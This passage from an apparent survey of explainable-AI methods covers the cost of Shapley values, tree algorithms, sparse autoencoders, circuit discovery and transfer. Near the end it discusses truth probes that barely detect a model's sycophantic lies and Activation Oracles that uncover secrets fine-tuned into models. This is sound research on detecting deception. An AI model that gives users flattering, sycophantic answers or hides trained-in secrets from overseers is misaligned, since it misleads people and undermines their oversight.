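Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of records. A million records with 20 features each would take one computer about 33 years, but 1,000 computers could share the work and finish in 12 days. Ten extra features would multiply the work by 1,024 and cancel that gain. A larger target model takes longer to produce each output. If a language model takes a second per output instead of a millisecond, explaining a single input with 20 features takes 12 days on one computer.

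The simplest remedy is to define fewer features. *Shapley in Context* (2026) uses a language model to score the risks that companies describe in their annual filings. For large American companies, this section averages about 13.5 pages but has only five headings. If the text under each heading counts as one feature, the exact calculation takes 2^5 = 32 calls to the model. But a value for all the text under a heading doesn't show which sentence mattered.

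### When a fast exact algorithm exists

An algorithm can avoid the 2^d evaluations if it uses the model's internal structure. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 algorithms. Those that only query the model work on any model, but their estimates vary randomly. Those designed for one type of model are much faster but rely on assumptions.

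Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, worked out when Shapley values can be computed exactly and quickly. For linear models, decision trees and sets of trees that predict a number, baseline and interventional values take polynomial time, so the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Conditional values for the same models are NP-hard when the data distribution comes from a finite dataset, which means no polynomial-time algorithm exists for them unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For neural networks, and for sets of trees that output a class, even baseline values are hard to compute.

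Computing exact Shapley values for neural networks is NP-hard, because a fast method could also solve the satisfiability problem, a standard NP-hard problem that asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Take any formula with d true-or-false variables, and build a network with d + 1 inputs that outputs 1 if the formula is true and the extra input is on, and 0 otherwise. Let every input be 1 and every baseline value 0. Each subset of the first d features then corresponds to one way of making the variables true or false. Adding the extra input to a subset raises the output by 1 if that choice satisfies the formula and by 0 if not. The Shapley value of the extra input averages these increases with positive weights, so it is above zero exactly when some choice satisfies the formula.

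The theorem rules out a fast exact method that works for every network, but it allows for good estimates and for fast methods on particular networks. For example, if the formula has 30 variables and only one satisfying choice, which sets 15 of them to true, the extra input's Shapley value is about one in five billion. An estimate of zero would wrongly imply that the formula can't be satisfied, but it would be accurate enough as an attribution.

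Switching from Shapley values to a similar score may not make the calculation easier. *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (2025) found that computing SHAP and some related scores is about as hard as computing the model's expected output, though a few scores may be easier.

Boosted trees add up the scores of many trees and then compare the total with a threshold to choose a class. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values, so an algorithm can treat each tree separately and add the results. This no longer works once the threshold is applied. A bank that uses boosted trees can therefore get exact explanations of the total score much more easily than of the yes-or-no decision.

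### Exact values for decision trees

Within a tree, the same additivity lets an algorithm treat each leaf separately. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) illustrates this with medical data. In a simplified version, one leaf adds 4 to the output for people under 55 with a blood sugar of at least 75. The patient is 35 with a sugar level of 60, and the baseline is 60 years old with a level of 80. Neither reaches the leaf, but a mixture with the patient's age and the baseline's sugar does. Suppose the features switch one at a time from the baseline's values to the patient's. If age switches first, the output rises by 4, then falls by 4 when sugar switches. If sugar switches first, neither step changes the output. Averaged over the two orders, the leaf contributes +2 to age, −2 to sugar and nothing to any other feature.

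A large background dataset also makes explanations difficult to scale. Nadel and Wettenstein explained about 3 million network connections against a background of 4.9 million, which makes nearly 15 trillion pairs. Their algorithm, WOODELF, avoids comparing the records in each pair. At each split on the path to a given leaf, a record either follows the path or leaves it, so in a tree with six levels of splits it has one of at most 64 patterns. The algorithm counts how many background records have each pattern, calculates the contribution of every combination of patterns once, and then looks up the answer for each record.

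| Algorithm | Time for the 3 million records |
|---|---|
| First polynomial-time algorithm (2020) | 8 years (estimate) |
| Version for graphics processors (2022) | 3 months (estimate) |
| First algorithm to avoid comparing pairs (2023) | 44 minutes |
| WOODELF, ordinary processor (2025) | 162 seconds |
| WOODELF, graphics processor (2025) | 16 seconds |

The 8-year figure overstates how long users of the older algorithm had to wait, because the standard SHAP package uses at most 100 background records. With 100 records, the same job would take roughly an hour and a half. The main gain is that users can now use more background records. This matters because Hwang and colleagues got different reasons for the same decision from different samples of 100.

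WOODELF's preparation time grew as 3^D, where D is the depth of the tree, so it became impractical beyond about 12 levels. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduces this factor to 2^D by using a regularity in the table of contributions. At depth 12, one large job took under 2 minutes instead of 58, and the new version could handle trees up to depth 21 on a machine with 50 gigabytes of memory. The old limit matters in practice because the best maximum depth for XGBoost was around 13 in a study of 38 datasets that the paper cites.

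### Sampling

For other models, researchers usually estimate each feature's credit. A simple method draws m random orders of the features and averages each feature's credit across them. According to *Selective Explanations* (2024), this takes m·d + 1 runs of the model for d features. With 20 features and 100 orders, that is 2,001 runs, which take about two seconds at a millisecond each.

Sampling orders introduces random error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. For max at (1.00, 0.99), each order gives x1 a credit of either 1.00 or 0.01, so the standard error after 100 orders is about 0.05. Halving it takes 400 orders. Because the true values, 0.505 and 0.495, are so close, a user would need about 26,500 orders to have a 95% chance of ranking x1 first.

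Following each random order with its reverse can greatly reduce sampling error, because the errors of the two orders partly cancel. With two features they cancel completely, so one pair of orders gives the exact answer for max.

KernelSHAP, the best-known estimator, uses regression instead. For max, it looks for attributions φ1 and φ2 that add up to 1.00 and minimise

(1.00 − φ1)² + (0.99 − φ2)²,

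where 1.00 and 0.99 are the outputs with only x1 or only x2 switched on. The solution is (0.505, 0.495), the exact Shapley values. With many features, KernelSHAP runs the model on a random sample of subsets, and the solution becomes an estimate. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) notes that an accurate estimate can need thousands of runs per input, which is impractical for models that process images and text together.

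Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, combine sampling with the fast algorithms for trees. They run the model on random subsets, fit boosted trees to the outputs, and compute the trees' Shapley values exactly. They then use sampling to estimate only the part of the model that the trees missed. On eight datasets, the error was up to 11 times lower than with random orders and up to 6.5 times lower than with KernelSHAP. But with few samples, the trees fit badly and KernelSHAP does better. *ShaplEIG* (2026) describes the method as state of the art.

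### Networks trained to explain

When there are many records to explain, training a second network to output the attributions directly can take less computation than explaining each one separately. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains such a network without computing Shapley values for the training data. Each training step picks a random input and a random subset of its features, runs the target model, and penalises the squared difference between the change in output and the sum of the predicted attributions for that subset. This applies KernelSHAP's objective across the whole dataset, so the network can use what it learned from one input on similar ones. On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 runs of the model per input to match the trained network's accuracy.

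The network can also learn from poor estimates, because random errors tend to cancel over many examples. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) trained such a network on images divided into 196 patches. The network's error was similar to that of KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples, although the estimates it learned from used about a tenth as many. Training added little to the computation needed to produce those estimates.

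The main drawback is that each explainer is trained for one target model. Whenever that model is updated, the user must retrain the explainer or risk explaining the old version. FastSHAP's default setting also estimates conditional values, so it can give credit to features that the model does not use.

Whether training an explainer saves time overall depends on the number of records to explain. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, trained an explainer that takes less than 50 milliseconds per text and needs as few as 5,000 training examples. But producing these examples took about 184 seconds per restaurant review, or more than ten days for 5,000 on one graphics processor. Compared with a quick KernelSHAP estimate, which takes 3.5 seconds, the trained explainer saves time only after about 270,000 reviews. Compared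 with estimates computed as thoroughly as its training examples, it saves time after about 5,000.

### How the budget affects reliability and robustness

A quick estimate may be too unreliable to use. Yang and colleagues reran KernelSHAP with different seeds on a BERT model that classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative. They compared the word rankings from different runs by rank correlation and by how many of the top five words two runs shared.

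| Samples per review | Rank correlation between runs | Shared words in the top five | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 |

The first three sample sizes are typical of published work. Even after two minutes of computing, two runs differed on average in more than one of the top five words. Rankings were less stable for longer texts.

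The mean squared difference between runs, another common measure, did not reveal the problem. With 25 samples it rounded to 0.00, although the rankings were practically unrelated. Someone who checked only this measure would have considered the setting that needed the least computation the most reliable.

The trained explainer always gives the same estimate for the same input, and Yang and colleagues found that its estimates stayed stable when they trained it with different seeds. They could also check its estimates against the careful ones it had learned to predict.

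Robustness tests multiply the computing time because they need many explanations for each input. At 123 seconds per explanation, the 40 calls that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed for each search with SHAP would take 82 minutes for one review, and the 200 they allowed for faster explainers would take almost seven hours. Using fewer samples makes the search faster but the explanations noisier, and the search may then pick a neighbour whose explanation differs mainly because of sampling error. A reliability test over 25 retrained models multiplies the computing time by another 25 and adds the time needed to train the models.

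### Interactions in long texts

An attribution for a long text can also miss how words work together. In "Her acting never fails to impress", attribution methods give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, although the positive meaning comes from the pair. An interaction is an effect that a group of features has only jointly. For max at (1.00, 0.99), let s1 and s2 be 1 when the corresponding feature is switched on and 0 when it has its baseline value of zero. Then the output is exactly

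1.00·s1 + 0.99·s2 − 0.99·s1·s2.

The last term shows that the second input adds nothing once the first is present, which the Shapley values hide.

A text of 1,000 words contains more than 8 trillion groups of five words that could interact. Earlier methods tried all groups up to a certain size and stopped being practical at about 20 features. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It uses a technique from error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a noisy signal. SPEX hides words in patterns chosen so that each important interaction leaves a recognisable trace in the model's outputs. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of words, so going from 100 words to 1,000 takes only about 50% more runs.

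The total is still high, about 20,000 runs for 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut it about tenfold by using another regularity. When a group of words has a strong joint effect, the smaller groups within it usually do too. In two tasks, this was true of over 80% of the relevant subgroups. Boosted trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX fits trees to the outputs for randomly masked texts and extracts the interactions from them. Running time fell less, about threefold for a small text model and fivefold for a larger model that matches images with captions, presumably because fitting the trees also takes time.

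Both methods predict the model's output on masked texts better than a linear model does, ProxySPEX by roughly 15% to 25%. But a random mask hides about half of the words and rarely leaves a text that anyone would write, so good predictions on masked texts are weak evidence about how the model processes a complete document. The assumption of few interactions could also fail. For example, if a model's output depends on whether positive words outnumber negative ones, that output is spread over a vast number of small interactions.

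These tests used language models with at most 8 billion parameters. The number of runs doesn't have to grow with the size of the model, but each run takes more computation. At one second per run, 2,000 runs for one text take over half an hour, though a company with enough hardware could do them all at once.

### Dictionaries for large models

A sparse autoencoder, which helps explain a model's internal parts, takes a lot of compute to train, but researchers can then use it on any number of inputs. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a set of sparse autoencoders and related tools for the Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. Producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters, at least 37 times as many as the largest Gemma 3 model has. That total covers several kinds of tool and every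 model size, so training one autoencoder for one layer involves only a tiny fraction of those parameters.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page lists tools for every layer of Gemma 3, but a single dictionary for a layer misses entries that other training runs would find.

For larger models, the published evidence is older. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024. With the best settings, the training loss fell roughly as a power law as the amount of computation increased, which lets researchers predict the benefit of using more. The computation required is proportional to the number of entries times the number of training steps, and the best number of entries grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. A hundredfold increase in computation therefore calls for more than ten times as many entries. The researchers had little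 confidence that the loss was the best measure of quality.

Training data is another constraint. Researchers can store a model's activations and reuse them, or keep running the model to produce new ones. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) distinguishes the number of distinct activations from the total number shown during training. For each dictionary size, it estimates how many distinct activations are enough before more stop helping noticeably. Such estimates could reduce the need for storage on the scale of Gemma Scope 2.

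### Searching for circuits

Roy and colleagues wrote in 2022 that analyzing a network by hand took many hours and often explained only a handful of neurons or circuits in one network. They wanted a method that would work on a network of any size with little extra effort. Automated searches have since replaced some of the manual work. Patching one component at a time requires a separate run for each, while gradient-based methods score all components at once and then average the scores over many examples.

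*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared several such methods on attention heads and whole layers of neurons, allowing each method about 2,000 backward passes. Its own method, which learns the scores by training, averaged 2.0 on a measure of how much of the model's performance the circuits keep, where the full model counts as 1. Integrated gradients averaged 1.2. Both methods therefore found circuits that favoured the right answer more strongly than the full model did, so the scores are useful for finding components that promote a behaviour but less useful for judging whether a circuit imitates the model.

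Searching for interactions between components takes more compute. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, treating each head as a feature. This let them remove more heads than a linear method did without losing performance. They also found that interactions within a layer mattered more in deeper layers.

### What a person can read

Even with faster computers, people's reading speed limits how large a useful explanation can be. Craven already treated the size of an explanation as a drawback in 1996, counting the decision points and feature references in each extracted tree. TREPAN can query a network of any size, but its tree has to stay small enough to understand, even if the network's behavior is complicated.

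The same conflict affects newer methods. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 interactions were enough to match the accuracy of ProxySPEX's full set on two tasks. That is far fewer than trillions, but a list of 200 is still far too long for a refusal letter. If a company keeps only the top five interactions, the explanation is readable, but the company must measure its accuracy again.

Dictionaries have far too many entries for anyone to read unaided. At one minute per entry, a person would need about 2,200 hours, more than a working year, to label the 131,072 entries in one dictionary for one layer. Researchers therefore use language models to write the labels. Using one call to write each label and another to test it would take over 260,000 calls for that dictionary. This is feasible, but it leaves people relying on descriptions that nobody has read.

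Average label scores are a poor measure of a dictionary's quality. Ghosh and colleagues scored automatic labels by how well they predicted when an entry would be active. In one set of dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, increasing the training data from 5 million to 500 million tokens raised the score only from 0.659 to 0.683, although few of the smaller run's entries had a match in the larger one. Feature absorption became worse over the same range, with the score for avoiding it falling from 0.892 to 0.659. In feature absorption, a general entry stops responding to cases that a more specific entry covers, so the general entry's label includes cases where the entry is inactive.

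These dictionaries also used between about 1,900 and 2,000 entries for each token. Even with perfect labels, nobody could read that many for every word of a document. Sparser dictionaries help, but 64 active entries per token still add up to 32,000 for a 500-token text in a single layer. In practice, a person sees only a selection of the entries, so the explanation depends on the rule used to select them.

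### Whether quality holds as models grow

No study cited here isolates the effect of model size on the quality of explanations, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between dictionaries for Llama 3 8B than for Pythia 160M, but the Llama dictionaries were also four times as large, and larger dictionaries agree less.

The results for circuits depend on the search method. On the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, the fast gradient method did badly on models above 160 million parameters, although a slower search still found circuits that worked. Extending a method to a larger model because it is fast is therefore risky, since both methods may look equally good on the small models where it is practical to compare them.

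Explanations in words are the easiest to scale to large models, because a large model can write one as readily as a small one. It is unclear whether larger models' explanations are more informative, because Mayne and colleagues saw this trend in the Qwen 3 family but not among the proprietary models.

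## Generality across models, data and tasks

An explainer that copes with a larger model of the same kind may still fail on a different kind of model, or on the same model with different data. "Generality" can mean any of three things:

- model generality, if the explainer works on many kinds of model, such as neural networks, boosted trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers;
- data generality, if it works on many kinds of data, such as tables, images and text, without special training or restrictions;
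- transfer, if what it finds on one dataset still holds on another.

*Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* considers only model generality. It counts the architectures that a method can explain, so methods that only query the model rank highest.

An explainer can have one kind of generality without the others. Gradients can be computed for tables, images and the numbers that represent words, but they are useless for a decision tree, because its output is constant between splits. Even an explainer that runs on every model and every kind of data may produce a finding about one bank's customers that does not hold for another bank's.

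### Growing a tree from queries

TREPAN, which dates from 1995, can explain any classifier because it uses the model only as an oracle, a source of answers to queries. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, describe the procedure:

1. Run the network on every training example. The network's answers, not the true labels, are the classes that the tree has to reproduce.
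2. Start with a single node that contains all the examples.
3. Expand the node with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node.
4. If the node has fewer than 1,000 examples, generate more. Draw each feature's value at random from its distribution in the training data, respect the conditions on the path to the node, and ask the network for the class.
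5. Find the yes-or-no condition that best separates the classes, then try to improve it by adding others. The result has the form "at least m of these n conditions hold".
6. Make a new node a leaf if further queries show that it almost certainly contains only one class. Otherwise, return to step 3, until the tree reaches its size limit (15 splits in the experiments).

In step 3, a node with 90% fidelity that 40% of inputs reach scores 0.04. A node with 50% fidelity that only 10% of inputs reach scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. In ordinary tree learning, the deeper splits depend on very few examples, and step 4 solves this problem.

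Suppose a bank approves an application whenever max(x1, x2) is at least 0.5. TREPAN might start with the condition x1 ≥ 0.5 and then add x2 ≥ 0.5 to form a single split, "at least one of these conditions holds", which reproduces every decision. The procedure would be the same if the bank used boosted trees.

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data. All figures are percentages.

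| Dataset | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

On promoters, the tree disagreed with the network in about one case in seven. Even if the method can run on any model, a small tree may not describe that model well.

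Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN only on networks with at most one hidden layer, though they suggested that it would also work on nearest-neighbour classifiers. Craven later applied TREPAN to groups of networks, to a network that predicted exchange rates and to one that controlled lifts.

### What access to the model adds

Methods that use a model's internal structure work on fewer models. GradCAM needs a convolutional layer, and attention rollout needs attention weights. Of the 17 explainers benchmarked in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), three worked only on transformers. Layer-wise relevance propagation worked on every architecture tested, but its rules differed between architectures.

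In return, these methods can provide information that queries cannot. The two ways of building max from one ReLU unit, x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) and x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1), always give the same output, so it is impossible to tell them apart by querying the network. But at (x1, x2) = (1.00, 0.99), the unit is active only in the first. An engineer who wants to repair the network needs to know which version it uses. An outside auditor who can only send inputs to a commercial model has to use a query-only method.

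### Choosing units and baselines

A query-only explainer works by altering the input, so someone has to decide, for each kind of data, what counts as one unit of the input and what a missing unit looks like.

| | Loan record | Photograph (224 × 224) | Film review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible units | A column, or all the columns that encode one occupation | 50,176 pixels, or 196 patches | Tokens, words or sentences |
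| Possible replacements | Zero, the average, or another applicant's value | Black, grey, blur or noise | Deletion, a mask, or another word |
| Possible problem | An age of zero describes a newborn | A black patch can look like an object | Deleting "not" reverses the meaning |

TREPAN's methods of sampling and splitting data suit tables. If it drew each pixel of a photograph independently, it would produce random noise, and a reader would learn almost nothing from a split on the brightness of one pixel. So although TREPAN can explain many kinds of model, it suits few kinds of data.

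How a test replaces a feature's value can determine which explainer scores best, even for a linear model. For f = 3·x1 + x2 at the input (1, 5), setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting x2 to zero lowers it by 5, so gradient times input, (3, 5), ranks the features correctly. If the tester instead shifts a feature by a random amount that averages 0.5, the output changes by 1.5 on average for x1 and 0.5 for x2, so the plain gradient, (3, 1), gives the correct ranking.

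Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, report a general result of this kind for the deletion score, which measures how fast the output falls as the tester removes the most important features. For linear models, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE are optimal if features are removed by setting them to zero, while gradients and SmoothGrad are optimal if they are removed by adding random noise. In tests of more than 15 explainers on over 2,000 photographs, the ranking again depended heavily on this choice of baseline.

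The insertion score, which starts from an empty image and adds the important pixels first, gave more consistent rankings. But 80% of that score came from images very unlike natural ones, so the consistency is a weak reason to prefer it. For most baselines, the network confidently predicted a class even when the whole image had been replaced.

They propose generating an image that sets the network's second-to-last layer to zero and using it as the baseline. This requires access to the network's internal values and a new baseline for every network. Query-only methods that use such a baseline therefore depend on the model in a way they were supposed to avoid.

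Documents such as receipts combine words, page layout and images, and each kind of input needs its own baseline. Saifullah and colleagues tried every combination of candidate baselines, replaced between 10% and 80% of the units at random, and measured how well the model still performed. To make words comparable with image patches, they divided each word's total attribution by its number of tokens. A three-token word with a total of 0.6 therefore scores 0.2, below a one-token word with 0.3. This stops long words from gaining importance through length alone, but the total is more useful for judging the effect of removing the whole word.

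### Whether circuits transfer

Even with suitable units and baselines, an explanation found on one set of inputs may not hold on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this for circuits in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They made several versions of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, then checked whether a circuit found on one version reproduced the model's behaviour on another. The table counts pairs of versions across three models.

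| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding which object is in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits transferred in both directions for only 32% of pairs. That figure mostly reflects the box task, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. Any loss larger than the estimated noise counted as a failure, but some losses were large. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for retrieving the first object in the prompt recovered 93% of the model's performance when the question was about that object, but 27% when it was about the eighth.

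A high score on a mixed dataset does not rule out this problem. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on a mixture of addition and box questions in Llama 3.1 8B. The mixed circuit recovered 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on boxes, but the circuit found on addition alone scored −17% on boxes. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 28% in both. The search had apparently combined two mechanisms into one circuit.

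These results fit the more reassuring ones from Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose copying task closely resembles sequence completion, the one task on which every pair transferred in both directions. They also found that circuits for subject–verb agreement worked across rare and common words. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), by contrast, reports that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for the same agreement task when the sentence template changes. Changing the vocabulary thus seems to threaten transfer less than changing the structure of the prompt. However, the evidence about templates rests partly on how much the circuits overlap, and Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that circuits with little overlap can be interchangeable.

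Transfer between models is harder to study because the components of one model don't automatically correspond to those of another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes several ways mechanisms might correspond. In its experiments, the developmental milestones tracked during training were consistent across seeds and highly correlated across models, with some differences in timing.

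### Whether a truth probe detects new kinds of lie

A probe that reads truthfulness from a model's activations would be valuable if it worked on lies unlike those in its training data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five types of statement: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the other four.

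They scored about 0.55, little better than chance, on sycophantic lies, in which the model answered a science question and then changed its answer after a user who claimed expertise preferred a different one. Some of these may not be lies, since the user's credentials might have persuaded the model. Chat training also seems to make sycophantic lies harder to detect. Probes trained on four of the types scored 0.74 on them in the original model but 0.62 in the chat-trained version, so a finding may hold less well even in another version of the same model.

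A probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on all of them, so one direction in the activations can separate truth from falsehood in every tested case. This does not show that the probe would catch a new kind of lie, because its training included examples of each kind. Moving the activations along the general direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, whereas moving them along directions specific to one type increased it. The direction that transfers best for detecting truth may therefore play little part in producing true answers.

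Ying and colleagues could predict almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer to new data (R² = 0.98). They used its similarity to a probe trained on the new data, after adjusting for how the activations vary. The prediction has limited practical use because it requires that second probe.

Joshi and colleagues give a general reason why such findings fail to transfer. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, an analysis cannot separate them. A probe trained on plain statements has the same difficulty separating truth from anything that usually accompanies it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that one such probe, trained without chat formatting, can perform poorly in chat settings. One remedy is to train on more varied data. Another is to restrict the probe to fewer directions. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports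 better transfer when probes for deception and sycophancy use only the main directions along which a model's personas differ.

### General and specialised dictionaries

Transfer is a different question for sparse autoencoders, because the training text determines which features the dictionary contains. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but a dictionary of 34 million features covered only about 60% of them. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) cite this example in *Resurrecting the Salmon* to argue for specialised dictionaries. Their dictionaries for Gemma 2, trained on 195,000 medical questions and answers, explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance in the activations than general dictionaries did.

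This comparison favours the specialised dictionaries, which were trained on the kind of text the researchers care about. They may also be less reliable, since they were trained on only 49 million tokens. Ghosh and colleagues found that after about that much training, most of a dictionary's entries had no match in the dictionary from a longer run, though they used broader text.

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) found that dictionaries trained on general text distinguished the meanings of a word with higher recall, while those trained on text from the test's own domain did so with higher precision. A compromise is to keep the general dictionary and train a small second one on its errors. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) did this for Russian text, chemistry and United Nations debates, and the small dictionaries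 captured features that the general one had missed.

Dictionary entries also don't consistently handle new data better than the raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) changed the language of some test questions and replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in others. Classifiers built on dictionary entries often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. For images, however, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that dictionary entries did better than the original representation on unfamiliar data.

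### Whether benchmark rankings transfer

Published benchmarks can disagree about explainers, which makes it hard for users who cannot test every method to choose one. Klein and colleagues found that 18 earlier studies had reached contradictory verdicts on some methods, including GradCAM. They then tested 17 explainers on images and three-dimensional data, using 20 metrics for faithfulness, robustness and complexity. For four methods, including occlusion and DeepLIFT, metrics for the same property agreed on the method's rank significantly better than chance in only about 27% of cases. The metrics agreed in most cases for KernelSHAP and for expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines.

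Expected gradients performed best overall in one benchmark. Saifullah and colleagues instead ranked occlusion first on documents, and they judged one version of the infidelity score unreliable. Both benchmarks may be right, but a user with a new kind of data cannot assume that either method will be the best choice.

How faithful an explanation method is also depends on the model. *ICE* (2026) measured how often attention-based explanations won a faithfulness test on text. The table gives these win rates in per cent.

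| Text | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 60.6 | 53.2 | 53.2 |
| Long film reviews | 44.0 | 52.5 | 71.3 |
| Pairs of sentences | 64.0 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| News topics | 70.8 | 47.5 | 56.0 |

News was the best dataset for GPT-2 and the worst for Llama 3.1. Deleting words gave higher scores than the other way of removing them on short reviews, but usually lower scores on long reviews. With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and explainer had a win rate below 50%. Most of these used gradients, which gave the most weight to function words at the start of the sentence.

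Scores also vary across tabular datasets. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), the rank correlation used to measure SHAP's faithfulness was about 0.6 on Californian house prices but about 0.3 on wine quality, where the chemical features are correlated. SHAP's reliability varies too. When Hwang and colleagues reran it with different random backgrounds, the top feature stayed first about 96% of the time on two datasets and 70% of the time on a third.

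Metrics can disagree about a single explanation as well as about averages. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines cases in which two criteria prefer opposite explanations of the same output. For example, whether the gradient of the max function or its smoothed version is better depends on the size of the changes to the input. For explanations in words, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two yes-or-no tests of faithfulness to answers from four language models. On commonsense questions, the tests disagreed 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected if each result were a coin toss.

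### Building the explanation into the model

A developer can build a model that needs no separate explainer, rather than look for an explainer that works on everything. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use inherently interpretable models, because an explanation that does not match a black box perfectly must be wrong about it in some cases. She also disputed, especially for tabular data, the assumption that such models are less accurate than black boxes.

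A hospital could combine the two approaches by discarding the neural network and making its predictions with the tree that TREPAN extracted. The tree would then be the model in use, so it would describe that model exactly. On the heart disease data, this would lower accuracy from 84.5% to 81.8%, still above the 71.0% of the tree learned directly from the data.

A small tree can't replace a language model, but Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built interpretable parts into a language model, Steerling-8B, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The model has a layer of concepts just before its output, and it scores each possible next token by adding the contributions of these concepts and a remainder. If "medicine" contributes 2.0, another concept −0.5 and the remainder 0.7, the score is 2.2, and deleting "medicine" from that layer lowers it to exactly 0.2. The training also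 included text with missing tokens, so the model has a learned response to an absent word, which largely solves the problem of choosing a baseline.

The drawbacks are considerable. Madsen and colleagues had to label over a trillion tokens with a vocabulary of more than 33,000 concepts. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In controlled comparisons, the concept layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale, so the layer does not account for the whole gap. The exact sum also covers only the last step. An ordinary transformer still determines which concepts are active, and explaining how it does so requires other methods.

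Activation Oracles are a compromise that leaves the original model unchanged. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The roughly one million training examples included questions about hidden instructions and the sentiment of a text. They then tested whether the oracles could find secrets that fine-tuning had put into a model and that appeared nowhere in the prompt. In a game with a secret word, an oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internal values. The oracles matched or beat every earlier method on three of four such tasks.

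An oracle can therefore answer questions very different from those it was trained on, but each one works only on the model it was trained on and fine-tuned versions of that model. That restriction is reasonable for a developer who will study one model for months, since training the oracle for Llama 3.3 70B took only 90 hours of processor time. But a bank that wants to know whether its new neural network relies on postcodes more than its old boosted trees did needs a method that measures both models in the same units and against the same baseline.
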